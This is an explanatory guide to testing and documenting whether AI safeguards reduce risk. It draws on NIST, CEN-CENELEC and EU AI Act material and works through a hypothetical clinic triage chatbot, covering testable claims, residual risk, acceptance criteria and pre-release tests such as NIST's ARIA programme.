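# Testing whether AI systems reduce their risks in real use, and documenting the evidence

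## What the terms mean and which standards define them

Developers and deployers of AI systems often claim that safeguards keep risks low. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure intended to make a harm rarer or less severe, such as a filter on a model's answers or a human who takes over difficult cases. Testing such a claim requires stating it precisely enough that evidence could refute it, gathering that evidence before release and during use, and keeping records that another person can check. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from quality management, software testing and the safety rules for medical devices, and standards bodies in Europe and the United States are now adapting it to AI systems.

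In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses a chatbot to answer its phone line. Callers describe their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them whether they need urgent care. The risk is that it tells a caller who needs urgent care to wait. The mitigation is a rule, separate from the language model, that scans the caller's words for warning signs such as chest pain or slurred speech and passes the call to a nurse when it finds one.

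The clinic's manager might say that the rule exists, that it passed a test, or that fewer callers came to harm because of it. These claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. An engineer can confirm that the rule exists by checking the live system's configuration. Showing that it passed a test requires a set of calls, a count of the results, and an acceptance criterion, meaning the result that the clinic decided beforehand would be good enough. Showing that it reduced harm is much harder, because the clinic has to find out what happened to callers after they hung up and estimate what would have happened without the rule.

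The rule can exist and still catch almost nothing. It can also pass its test and leave callers no safer, for example if it sends every urgent call to a nurse's line that nobody staffs after 6 p.m. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as the clinic opening a walk-in service the same month, so a good outcome does not by itself show that the safeguard worked. A mitigation claim must be more specific than any of the manager's remarks. It must specify the measure, the risk, the level the measure keeps that risk below, and the users and conditions for which this holds. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place.

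CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the main European text on the subject, also treats these matters separately. It is a draft standard, numbered prEN 18228, that two European standards bodies circulated for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents has one heading for implementing and verifying risk controls, another for evaluating residual risk, and a third for the information a provider collects before and after release.

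### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

The other main source of definitions is the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It defines four words that AI developers use loosely.

Evaluation is the broadest term. It means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The result need not be a number; for example, a nurse could evaluate the invented chatbot by reading fifty of its conversations and writing a reasoned judgement against a checklist.

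Testing is one of many evaluation methods. NIST defines it narrowly, as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. NIST's examples are measuring how many inputs from a given dataset a system answers as expected, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes a looser definition from the 29119 series of software-testing standards, in which testing covers any activities that help people discover and evaluate the properties of a "test item". A test item can be a requirements document or a user guide. Unplanned experimenting with the chatbot would count as testing under the European draft, but NIST's definition would also require a written procedure that others could repeat. The narrow definition is better for judging evidence, because a reader who doubts the result can ask for the procedure and run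 it again.

NIST also criticizes the term "red teaming", which in AI usually means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a system fail. Some common uses in AI conflict with each other and with the term's use in other fields. A report that a system "passed red teaming" therefore conveys very little unless its author says who attacked the system, what access they had, and what would have counted as a failure.

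Verification and validation are types of evaluation that compare a system with its specification and its intended use, respectively. CEN-CENELEC, following the quality-management vocabulary ISO 9000, defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. NIST, which also draws on ISO 9000, describes validation as ensuring that the product meets the requirements of a particular application or intended use.

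A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the invented clinic's contract has one requirement, that the software connect a caller to a nurse within a minute if the caller uses any of forty listed phrases. The provider plays 400 recorded calls through the system, ten for each phrase, and all 400 reach a nurse in time. The provider has verified the requirement. The clinic's staff then listen to real callers. A man says that his father has gone grey and can't get his words out. A woman who is having a heart attack describes bad indigestion. Someone with little English says "heavy, here". None of them uses a listed phrase, so the chatbot advises all three to wait. The system meets its specification but fails validation, because the clinic needed it to catch urgent callers and the contract required only a response to listed phrases, which is easier to measure.

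Running the same 400 calls again would not expose this fault, because the fault is in the list. Finding it takes someone who knows the callers. According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, whereas verification does not. NIST adds that this knowledge is usually spread across several parties. The developer of a model understands the model but seldom sees how resellers and end users apply it, while the end user understands the need but lacks the developer's technical insight. Even a thorough test report from the developer will therefore tend to support verification, and the deployer will have to supply or commission much of the evidence for validation.

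Evaluators can also draw the system's boundary in the wrong place. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess an AI system's security but examines only the model. The organisation's findings do not describe the system's security because they leave out the infrastructure. In the invented clinic, the equivalent mistake would be to test the warning rule and ignore the telephone queue behind it.

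Providers validate an AI system against its intended purpose, which they define themselves. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of the term from the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. If a brochure promises safe triage for every caller, the provider has to validate the system for every caller. The draft also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. A likely example is a worried parent asking the hypothetical chatbot about a newborn when the instructions limit it to adults.

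Verification and validation both rest on objective evidence, which CEN-CENELEC, again following ISO 9000, defines as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Observation, measurement and testing can all produce it. Even a screenshot of the configuration page is objective evidence that the rule exists, and the 400 calls are objective evidence that the software recognises its forty phrases. Neither shows whether callers came to less harm. When a provider writes that objective evidence supports a safeguard, a reader should ask which statement the data support and how strongly, because the definition does not distinguish strong evidence from weak.

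NIST acknowledges limits to evaluating current systems. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and many findings will be tendencies or likelihoods. Results become outdated because the environment changes and some systems keep learning, and some objectives are hard to turn into tests. These limits affect the parts of the invented chatbot unequally. The warning rule is ordinary code, so an engineer can work out exactly what it does with a given sentence. When testing the language model that talks to the callers, the engineer will mostly get frequencies.

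### Testing in real-world conditions

NIST observes that a system that works well in one evaluation may work less well in deployment because people interact with it differently there. This has led to interest in testing systems where people will use them. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines real-world conditions testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in the setting the provider intends for it. The draft adapts this definition from the AI Act, replacing the phrase "in real-world conditions", which made the Act's definition circular, with a reference to the context of use or the deployment environment.

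The definition excludes much of what people loosely call real-world testing. Replaying recordings of real calls does not count, because the chatbot's answers reach nobody. Having actors phone in with scripted symptoms does not count either, because the situation is simulated. On a plain reading, the definition also excludes attempts to trick the chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose, because they fall outside the chatbot's intended purpose, though they may still be well worth making. Because the testing is temporary, the definition also leaves out post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from use for as long as the system is in service, in order to spot any need for corrective or preventive action.

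Field tests, in which ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks under observation, do not always meet the definition of testing in real-world conditions. The invented clinic could run a useful field test by giving volunteers cards with made-up symptoms, but that test would not meet the definition. A test in which the chatbot answered genuine callers for two weeks while a nurse listened to every call would meet it. The draft's term for participants is "subjects", and their participation can require informed consent. The testing may happen before release and may concern usability as well as technical performance. The AI Act has its own rules on when a provider may run such tests with live users.

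### Who writes the standards and what force they have

None of these definitions binds a provider by itself. An organisation is generally free to ignore a standard unless a law or a contract gives it force. The European Commission's guidance on standards for the AI Act explains how certain standards gain legal effect in the EU. The Commission first asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers stated legal requirements. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, drafts the standard. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish the text, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on it is a harmonised standard that confers a presumption of conformity, which means that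 authorities presume a system complying with it meets the legal requirements it covers, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise.

By late October 2026, the Official Journal had cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other standards for high-risk systems as still under development.

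EN 18286 changes rather little for someone who has to test a safeguard, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything". The standard covers an organisation's governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, all of which Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. The provider of the invented chatbot could follow the standard faithfully and gain the presumption of conformity with Article 17, but that presumption would not cover whether the warning rule catches urgent callers.

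prEN 18228, which has clauses on risk control and testing, comes closest to that matter, but it is still a draft. Its cover page says that it can change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. The definitions above will probably not change, since nearly all of them come from the Act or from established ISO vocabulary. The related standards are less settled. In May the draft depended on a companion text, prEN 18229-1, that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed those subjects as three separate parts.

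The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, and the finished version will not specify one either. For example, it will not tell the invented clinic what share of urgent callers a chatbot may miss.

The table lists the pending European drafts that matter most for evidence about safeguards, as they stood on the Luxembourg data sheet. The right-hand column illustrates how each title would apply to the invented triage service.

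| Draft | Subject | What it would touch in the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | The acceptable rate of missed urgent callers, and the choice of safeguards |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | The record of each call and of whether the rule fired |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | What the clinic learns about the chatbot's limits |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | The nurse who takes over the call |
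| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Attempts to disable or bypass the rule |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Higher miss rates among callers with little English |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | The calls behind the chatbot's training and testing |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | How an assessor checks the system against the requirements |

There is a further gap if the chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model. According to European Parliament researchers, the Commission had not requested any standards for such models as of October 2026. The Commission directs their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

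The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent. This matters to anyone who will have to rely on the presumption or contest it, because in practice a cited standard settles much of what the Act's general language leaves open.

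Outside Europe, the closest thing to a finished standard for testing AI is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025, published in November 2025 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO (2025), it gives requirements and guidance for applying the 29119 software-testing series to AI systems, and uses a system's risks to choose suitable test practices. It is a technical specification, a form ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and costs 159 Swiss francs. The Luxembourg data sheet still listed the wider 42119 series as under development in July 2026, so a supplier who claims to follow "ISO 42119" should name the part. Following the specification does not give a system a presumption of conformity with EU law.

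Suppliers may also point to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a management system standard that sets out how an organisation should run its AI activities. An auditor who certifies a company against it examines how the company works but does not measure any product's error rate. Meeting the standard also does not satisfy the AI Act's quality management requirement. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's, so it requested the new standard that became EN 18286.

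NIST's outline has the least formal force of these texts, because a provider cannot comply with an outline. It belongs to a pilot project that NIST announced in March 2025, in which NIST writes early "zero drafts" and gives them to private-sector standards bodies. The proposed standard would define the terms, explain how testing, evaluation, verification and validation relate and what the limits of each are, and describe the governance an organisation needs to carry them out. One appendix would contain worked examples and another a catalogue of methods. NIST left out prescriptive technical methods because it judged that the field is moving too fast to standardise them.

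NIST took comments until 12 September 2025 and planned to write a full draft next. That draft would go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC work on AI. INCITS/AI could then propose it as an international project, which the international committee could accept or decline. From that point NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. Any resulting international standard would be voluntary.

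### When the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and all of its rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that timetable. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, whose uses the Act lists in Annex III, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, which Annex I covers, apply from 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to a timeline by European Parliament researchers.

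Late standards were a large part of the reason. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline, and then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, member states were also late in setting up their governance and their arrangements for conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The recitals state that all these delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers would have needed evidence of risk management before the document meant to explain what such evidence looks like was finished, and in some countries before the bodies meant to assess it were operating.

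The date that would bind the provider of the invented chatbot depends on the chatbot's classification, which depends partly on its intended purpose. Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage, which plausibly describes a chatbot that separates urgent callers from the rest, so a prudent provider would work towards December 2027. A chatbot that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, may also come under the Act by the product route. One test on that route is whether the AI is a safety component, which under the amending regulation depends on the purpose the provider has determined. An AI system fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if its only purpose is convenience, automation or efficient service. A provider who advertises that the chatbot protects patients would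 find it awkward to argue later that its only purpose is efficient service.

The new dates apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. If the Official Journal has not cited a risk management standard by 2 December 2027, providers of stand-alone systems will still have to meet the Act's risk management requirements. They will have to show that they do so with their own evidence, without the presumption of conformity.

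## Turning a risk and its mitigation into a testable claim

A provider who has to gather evidence before the risk management standard is finished can follow the order of work in its draft, prEN 18228. That sequence begins with what could go wrong and leads to a test that the system can fail. The German public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's text closed on 11 November 2026, and details may change, but the sequence comes from product safety, and makers of medical devices have long used a similar one.

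### From hazard to residual risk

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. In the invented clinic, the hazard is that the language model sometimes mistakes an urgent case for a minor one. A hazardous situation begins when the hazard reaches a person, as when a woman having a heart attack describes indigestion and the chatbot tells her to see how she feels in the morning. The harm is the damage to her heart that earlier treatment would have prevented. It may not happen if, for example, her husband ignores the advice and drives her to hospital. A count of bad advice in transcripts therefore measures hazardous situations, not harm.

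In CEN-CENELEC's draft, risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Analysts often estimate both in bands. In an example from Khlaaf, the "occasional" band runs from one in a thousand to one in ten. Such bands help a provider decide which hazards to deal with first, but they are too wide for testing a safeguard. A rule that halved the share of urgent callers told to wait, from 4% to 2%, would leave the likelihood in the "occasional" band.

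Khlaaf also separates system requirements, which describe what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. For a self-driving car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This requirement specifies the people at risk, the conditions and a numerical limit, so a tester could show that the car had violated it. The invented clinic's contract had only a system requirement, to connect callers who use a listed phrase. The corresponding safety requirement would limit how often the chatbot tells an urgent caller to wait, whatever words the caller uses.

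The next step is to choose a safeguard. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a German engineering association's explanation of the standard, lists three kinds in order of preference: inherently safe design, protective measures, and information and training for users. The invented clinic could remove the hazard by design if it never let the chatbot advise anyone to wait. The warning rule is a protective measure. A recorded message telling callers to ring the emergency number if they feel worse is information, and it relies on a frightened caller to act on it.

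The warning rule misses urgent callers who use none of its phrases. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the same weakness in keyword filters generally, which also block harmless content. In the invented clinic, the equivalent error would be sending minor complaints to a nurse.

A formula from Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test results to deployment decisions, helps to estimate the residual risk. It divides the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

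expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose the language model in the invented clinic misjudges 4% of urgent cases. The warning rule catches half of these errors, and one in ten of the callers it misses suffers harm from the delay. A misjudged caller then has a 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, chance of harm, so the clinic can expect harm to 0.04 × 0.05 of its urgent callers, or two in every thousand. The rule lowers the share of errors that go uncaught but does not change how often the model makes them. Replaying recorded calls can show how often the model misjudges an urgent case and how often the rule catches the error, but not how often a missed error causes harm, because that depends on what callers do after they hang up.

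The draft European standard covers the residual risk of individual hazards separately from the overall residual risk. A provider needs to assess both because safeguards interact. If the warning rule sends many more calls to the nurses, a caller with a real emergency may spend longer in the queue. A count of callers wrongly told to wait doesn't include that delay, but the overall judgement should. According to VDE, the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable, and if it is acceptable, the provider must describe the remaining risk in the instructions for use.

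### Acceptance criterion and test plan

A provider needs a criterion for calling a risk "acceptable". CEN-CENELEC's draft places the criteria for acceptable risk in clause 4, with the provider's general policy, before risk analysis in clause 6, risk evaluation in clause 7 and testing in clause 8. That order is sensible because a provider who has already seen the results is poorly placed to say what would have been good enough. For the invented clinic, the criterion is that no more than 2% of urgent cases are told to wait.

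The four parts of the testing clause cover general provisions, the test plan, real-world conditions testing, and test monitoring and reporting. The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them, and requires a written plan in the risk management file. The invented clinic's objective would be to find out whether the system stays within the 2% limit. The means would include the source of the test calls, the people who decide which were urgent, and the software release that answers them. The plan should also cover how the clinic will handle calls that cut off halfway, because leaving them out could hide some of the worst cases.

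Real-world conditions testing has its own heading because it exposes people to a system whose risk is still uncertain. The test plan therefore has to cover both how the clinic counts errors and how it protects callers, for example by having a nurse listen to every call and interrupt when needed.

In the draft's definition, test monitoring aims to ensure that testers follow the plan. A completion report then summarises the testing. According to a note to the definition, this report "may contain statistical analysis", so a summary without any would also fit. Anyone relying on the report should ask how many urgent calls were tested and how many were told to wait, because "passed" alone doesn't show whether the test covered ten calls or ten thousand.

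The order of the clauses does not exactly match the order of the work. The testing clause comes before the risk control clause, but the provider cannot test a safeguard that does not exist yet, and the risk control clause has a separate heading for verifying the measures. In practice, the invented clinic would test the chatbot first without the rule, to learn how large the problem is, and then with it, to see what remains.

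### Rewriting "our chatbot is safe for triage"

No result could refute the claim "our chatbot is safe for triage". If the chatbot missed one heart attack in ten, the provider could still reply that nothing is perfectly safe. Adding a number does not necessarily make such a claim testable. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which seldom comes with an explanation of what the 11% is a share of, for whom, or under which conditions.

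A testable version for the invented clinic is that **among urgent cases from adult callers, at most 2% are told to wait, at 95% confidence**. This is the core of the claim, and the test plan has to specify the rest. The table lists nine parts, with invented details.

| Part | In the invented triage claim | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 3.2, with its prompts, phrase list and call routing | The provider tests one release and sells another |
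| Users | Adults who ring about their own symptoms | The test includes only fluent, calm speakers |
| Setting | The clinic's phone line, day and night | The test runs only while nurses are on duty |
| Safeguard | The warning rule that passes calls to a nurse | The rule gets credit for the language model's work |
| Outcome | The system tells an urgent caller to wait | The provider counts something easier |
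| Comparison | The same release with the rule switched off | An improvement from another cause looks like success |
| Limit | 2% of urgent cases | Any result will do |
| Confidence | 95% | No misses in ten calls passes for proof |
| Time span | Calls from March to August 2027 | An old result supports a changed service |

Designers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is meant to behave properly, and Khlaaf proposes doing the same for AI systems generally. Without one, nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications. Srivastava applies a similar idea to evidence, arguing that it supports a claim only for the specified population, versions, time window and conditions. The version includes the prompts, tools, permissions and data around the model, because changing any of them can change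 what the system does.

Two terms in the claim need definitions before testing. "Urgent" could mean that two nurses judged the case urgent after reading the transcript without the chatbot's advice, or that the hospital found it was urgent the next day. These definitions will identify different callers. "Told to wait" has to include advice such as "keep an eye on it", or the provider could dispute every borderline call.

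The phrase "at 95% confidence" means that a system with a true rate above 2% will pass the test at most one time in twenty. Even if the system makes no mistakes, the test needs at least 149 randomly drawn urgent calls. A system with a true rate of exactly 2% will nearly always fail, so the invented provider has to build for a rate well below the limit.

In Srivastava's method, a claim about a rate is supported only if the upper end of the confidence range is at or below the limit. Suppose the invented chatbot tells 6 of 400 urgent callers to wait. The observed rate of 1.5% is below the limit, but the upper end of the range, just under 3%, is above it, so the claim is unresolved. Srivastava warns against treating an unresolved claim as evidence of safety. Evidence that the system breaches the limit, such as 40 misses in 400 calls, would refute the claim.

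The easiest way for a chatbot to meet the 2% limit is to send every caller to hospital, which would make the service useless and fill the emergency department. The claim therefore needs a second condition, such as a limit on how many callers with minor complaints the system treats as urgent.

The 2% claim also leaves open whether the safeguard caused the low rate. The language model might have kept the rate below 2% without the rule. A provider who wants to say that the mitigation works needs a comparative claim: **the safeguard cuts the rate of urgent adult callers told to wait from 4% to 2%.** To test it, the invented provider could replay the same recorded calls through two copies of the system that differ only in whether the rule is on. If the copy with the rule also has a newer language model, the provider can't tell which change caused any difference in the rate.

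Such a comparison has to account for the uncertainty in both rates. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a control and 1 of 80 with it, a 24-fold reduction in the raw rate. Dividing the upper bound of the rate with the control by the lower bound of the rate without it gives 0.41, so the cautious conclusion is that the control removes a little over half of the harm.

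### Who decides that 2% is good enough

prEN 18228 lets providers set the acceptable level themselves, so they can abuse it by choosing a limit they already expect to meet. For example, a provider who expects the hypothetical chatbot to miss 7% of urgent callers could set the limit at 8%, run an honest test and pass. The file would contain a criterion, a plan and a favourable result, but callers would be no safer.

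The usual reply is that no single number could suit every system. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes calibrating the Act's main requirements, such as human oversight and robustness, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Even the invented chatbot might need several limits, because a 2% miss rate could be tolerable if a nurse phones every caller back within the hour, but far too high if the chatbot is a caller's only contact until Monday.

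The reply justifies leaving the level open in a standard that covers everything from exam scoring to triage, but a provider must still justify the level it chooses. The best place to start is current practice. Suppose nurses used to answer the invented clinic's phone during the day and told 1.5% of urgent callers to wait. A chatbot that tells 2% to wait makes the service worse, even though it meets its limit and the warning rule halved the rate from 4%. At night, when callers used to reach an answering machine, the same 2% might be a large improvement. The clinic could reasonably set different limits for day and night.

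CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means accepted good practice and need not include the latest research. An annex covers objective evidence for setting the criteria. Current practice can be poor, though, so matching it is a minimum. It also helps to convert the percentage into a number of people, because a manager who would approve a percentage without much thought may hesitate over the number of people it represents. If the invented clinic takes 1,000 urgent calls a year, a 2% limit permits 20 callers to receive dangerous advice, and an 8% limit permits 80.

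Srivastava's other remedy is to fix the limit before the test. This stops a provider from moving the limit to fit the result, but not from choosing a lenient limit to begin with. A record that the limit was set before the test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the provider also justifies the limit. The objection is partly right, because following the finished standard will show that a provider set a limit, but somebody else will still have to judge whether that limit was adequate.

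### How a precise claim can still mislead

The crudest failure is to choose the limit after seeing the results, as when a provider sees that the upper end of the range is 3.4% and writes "at most 3.5%" into the report. More subtly, testers can keep the limit but change what counts, by dropping calls with poor sound, reclassifying a few missed cases as "not really urgent", or repeating the test until it passes. Some changes are unavoidable. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, note that sampling plans and metrics typically need adjusting once a trial meets recruitment shortfalls or technical problems, and they tell evaluators to document each deviation. A reader can accept a change that the clinic recorded before anyone counted the misses, but a change made afterwards in the provider's favour should count heavily against the claim.

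Proxy outcomes are harder to spot, because the number is often accurate. The invented provider might report that the rule fired in 99% of calls containing a listed phrase, or that the language model scored well on a medical exam. Neither figure measures how many urgent callers the system told to wait. In comments to NIST, Princeton researchers said their preliminary findings from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models were consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark scores and deployment results.

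"Told to wait" is also a proxy, since the clinic ultimately cares about harm. It is defensible because it is one step from the harm and the clinic can observe it in every call. The provider should disclose that it is a proxy, and should not present "fewer callers told to wait" as "fewer deaths" in its sales brochure.

A claim can leave users out explicitly or hide them in an average. The triage claim covers only adults, but parents will call about their children anyway, so the provider has to test those calls separately or make sure they go straight to a nurse. The gap is harder to see in an average. If 90% of the invented clinic's urgent callers speak fluent English and the chatbot misses 1% of them, it can miss 11% of the other callers and still average 2%. A claim that matters to both groups needs a separate limit for each.

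People who avoid the system are also missing from the data. For example, a caller who hangs up when a machine answers is never counted among the urgent cases. Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting people who do not use AI and giving their responses more weight in the analysis, so that the results do not describe only willing users.

### Two frameworks for planning the evaluation

A provider chooses the outcome and users before wording the claim, so it can word the claim well and still test the wrong thing. Two recent frameworks focus on that choice.

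NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", in which systems go through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the invented clinic, the concept might be missed urgency, and the Block might be the advice that urgent callers receive. An Event could be a replay of recorded calls, and a Tool could be the form on which nurses judge each call.

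The work has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The invented clinic states the decision it faces, such as whether to let the chatbot answer alone at night.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and assembles the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs them.
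4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision, including what they leave open.

Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, the hypothetical provider could add every phrase from the test calls to its warning list, which would raise its score even though next month's callers would use other words. TEVV-Athlon adds to the European sequence by starting from the organisation's own objectives, which can include benefits as well as risks. Because of that flexibility, two clinics could both complete a TEVV-Athlon and have results that nobody can compare.

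CIRCLE explains in more detail how evaluators find out what matters to the people affected. It has six stages, and the document from each stage feeds into the next stage. The right-hand column applies the stages to the invented clinic.

| Stage | Document | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | Nurses and callers explain that older people play down their symptoms |
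| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Evaluators define "understated urgency" and write tasks that would reveal it |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Callers of different ages and backgrounds try the system |
| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Evaluators score the transcripts and tie the results to the nurses' concern |
| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | The manager and nurses discuss what the results mean for the night service |
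| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | Staff watch for changes in how callers use the line |

The second stage helps most in making a claim testable. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work through it for a hypothetical school that worries about pupils relying too much on a chatbot. "Over-reliance" is too vague to count, so they break it down into behaviours, such as seeking the chatbot's approval instead of using one's own judgement. They then design a task, a grammar quiz that the chatbot marks. Evaluators look at what a pupil does when the chatbot marks a correct answer wrong. They turn each question about the transcript into a statement that they score yes or no, so that the scores can be added up across classrooms. The invented clinic could treat "older callers play down their symptoms" in the same way and end up with an outcome, a group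 of users and a limit.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower than automated testing, requires expertise from several disciplines, and may be beyond many teams working alone. A small clinic would probably have to use just the first two stages and leave the large trials to the provider. The forum behind CIRCLE, based at Virginia State University, is developing a shared facility in which large remote panels would test commercial systems, so that each organisation doesn't have to build its own.

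No evidence yet shows that these frameworks improve decisions. Schwartz and colleagues argue that CIRCLE makes measurements more valid, but they illustrate it with an invented classroom example and do not compare it with anything. NIST constructed an example assessment for its draft and asked commenters how useful the framework would be for new kinds of evaluation. Srivastava is the most explicit, stating that nobody has empirically validated the proposals in R-BED and listing seven hypotheses for others to test. A fair trial of any of these methods would give similar organisations the same system to assess, have only some of them use the method, and compare how well their decisions held up once real callers used the system.

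## Tests before release with fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

The hypothetical clinic claims that its system tells at most 2% of urgent adult callers to wait. Before release, the provider could check this with a fixed list of messages, with people who try to make the system fail, or with ordinary people who use it as callers would. It could also have a second AI model play the caller, or replay the clinic's recorded calls. The same system can look safe in one test and unsafe in another, because the tests differ in who writes the messages and whether a person has to understand the answer.

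NIST ran the first three kinds of test side by side in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), one kind is not enough because an evaluator needs to know whether a system produces a harmful answer, whether anyone will see it, how they will understand it, what they will do about it and what will follow. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure a model in isolation, so they can show only whether it produces the harmful answer.

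In the pilot, ARIA 0.1, five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. All were chatbots that exchanged text with a user. NIST tested them in three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) describe the pairings in the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*:

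- In **TV Spoilers**, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything after the episode the viewer has reached. This stands in for keeping dangerous information from people who ask for it.
- In **Meal Planner**, it suggests food that suits a person's diet or allergies. This stands in for systems that serve some groups worse than others.
- In **Pathfinder**, it plans travel. This stands in for false statements that a model makes with confidence.

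Stand-ins let NIST repeat a test without handling real personal data or hazards. They also make the results weaker evidence about the real risks, since a chatbot that withholds television spoilers may still explain how to culture a pathogen. Under the design document, each round of ARIA is to establish how well the scenarios approximate those risks.

Each scenario had guardrails, which in ARIA are rules about what the chatbot must withhold and what it must provide. A chatbot could violate them by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content, so one that refused every question would fail. In the invented clinic, the equivalent errors are telling an urgent caller to wait and sending a minor complaint to a nurse.

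### Fixed prompts

In ARIA's first level, called "model testing", a script sends prepared messages to the application to confirm that it and its safeguards do what the developer claims. An appendix to the pilot report (NIST, 2025) contains the three messages used for TV Spoilers, the eight for Meal Planner and the five for Pathfinder.

Some of the scenarios are well designed to catch mistakes. In the TV scenario, the user has watched *Friends* up to episode 22 of season 4 and wants no spoilers beyond it. The next two messages ask about Chandler's love interests and Monica's. The two characters get together right after that episode, so a chatbot that answers fully gives the plot away. In the meal scenario, the user asks for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and later for a version that suits someone with coeliac disease.

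The main strength of fixed prompts is that a tester can send exactly the same messages to two versions of a system. Rerunning a few hundred messages costs almost nothing, so fixed prompts are the cheapest way for the invented clinic to compare its chatbot with and without the warning rule, and to check that next month's release hasn't broken something that used to work.

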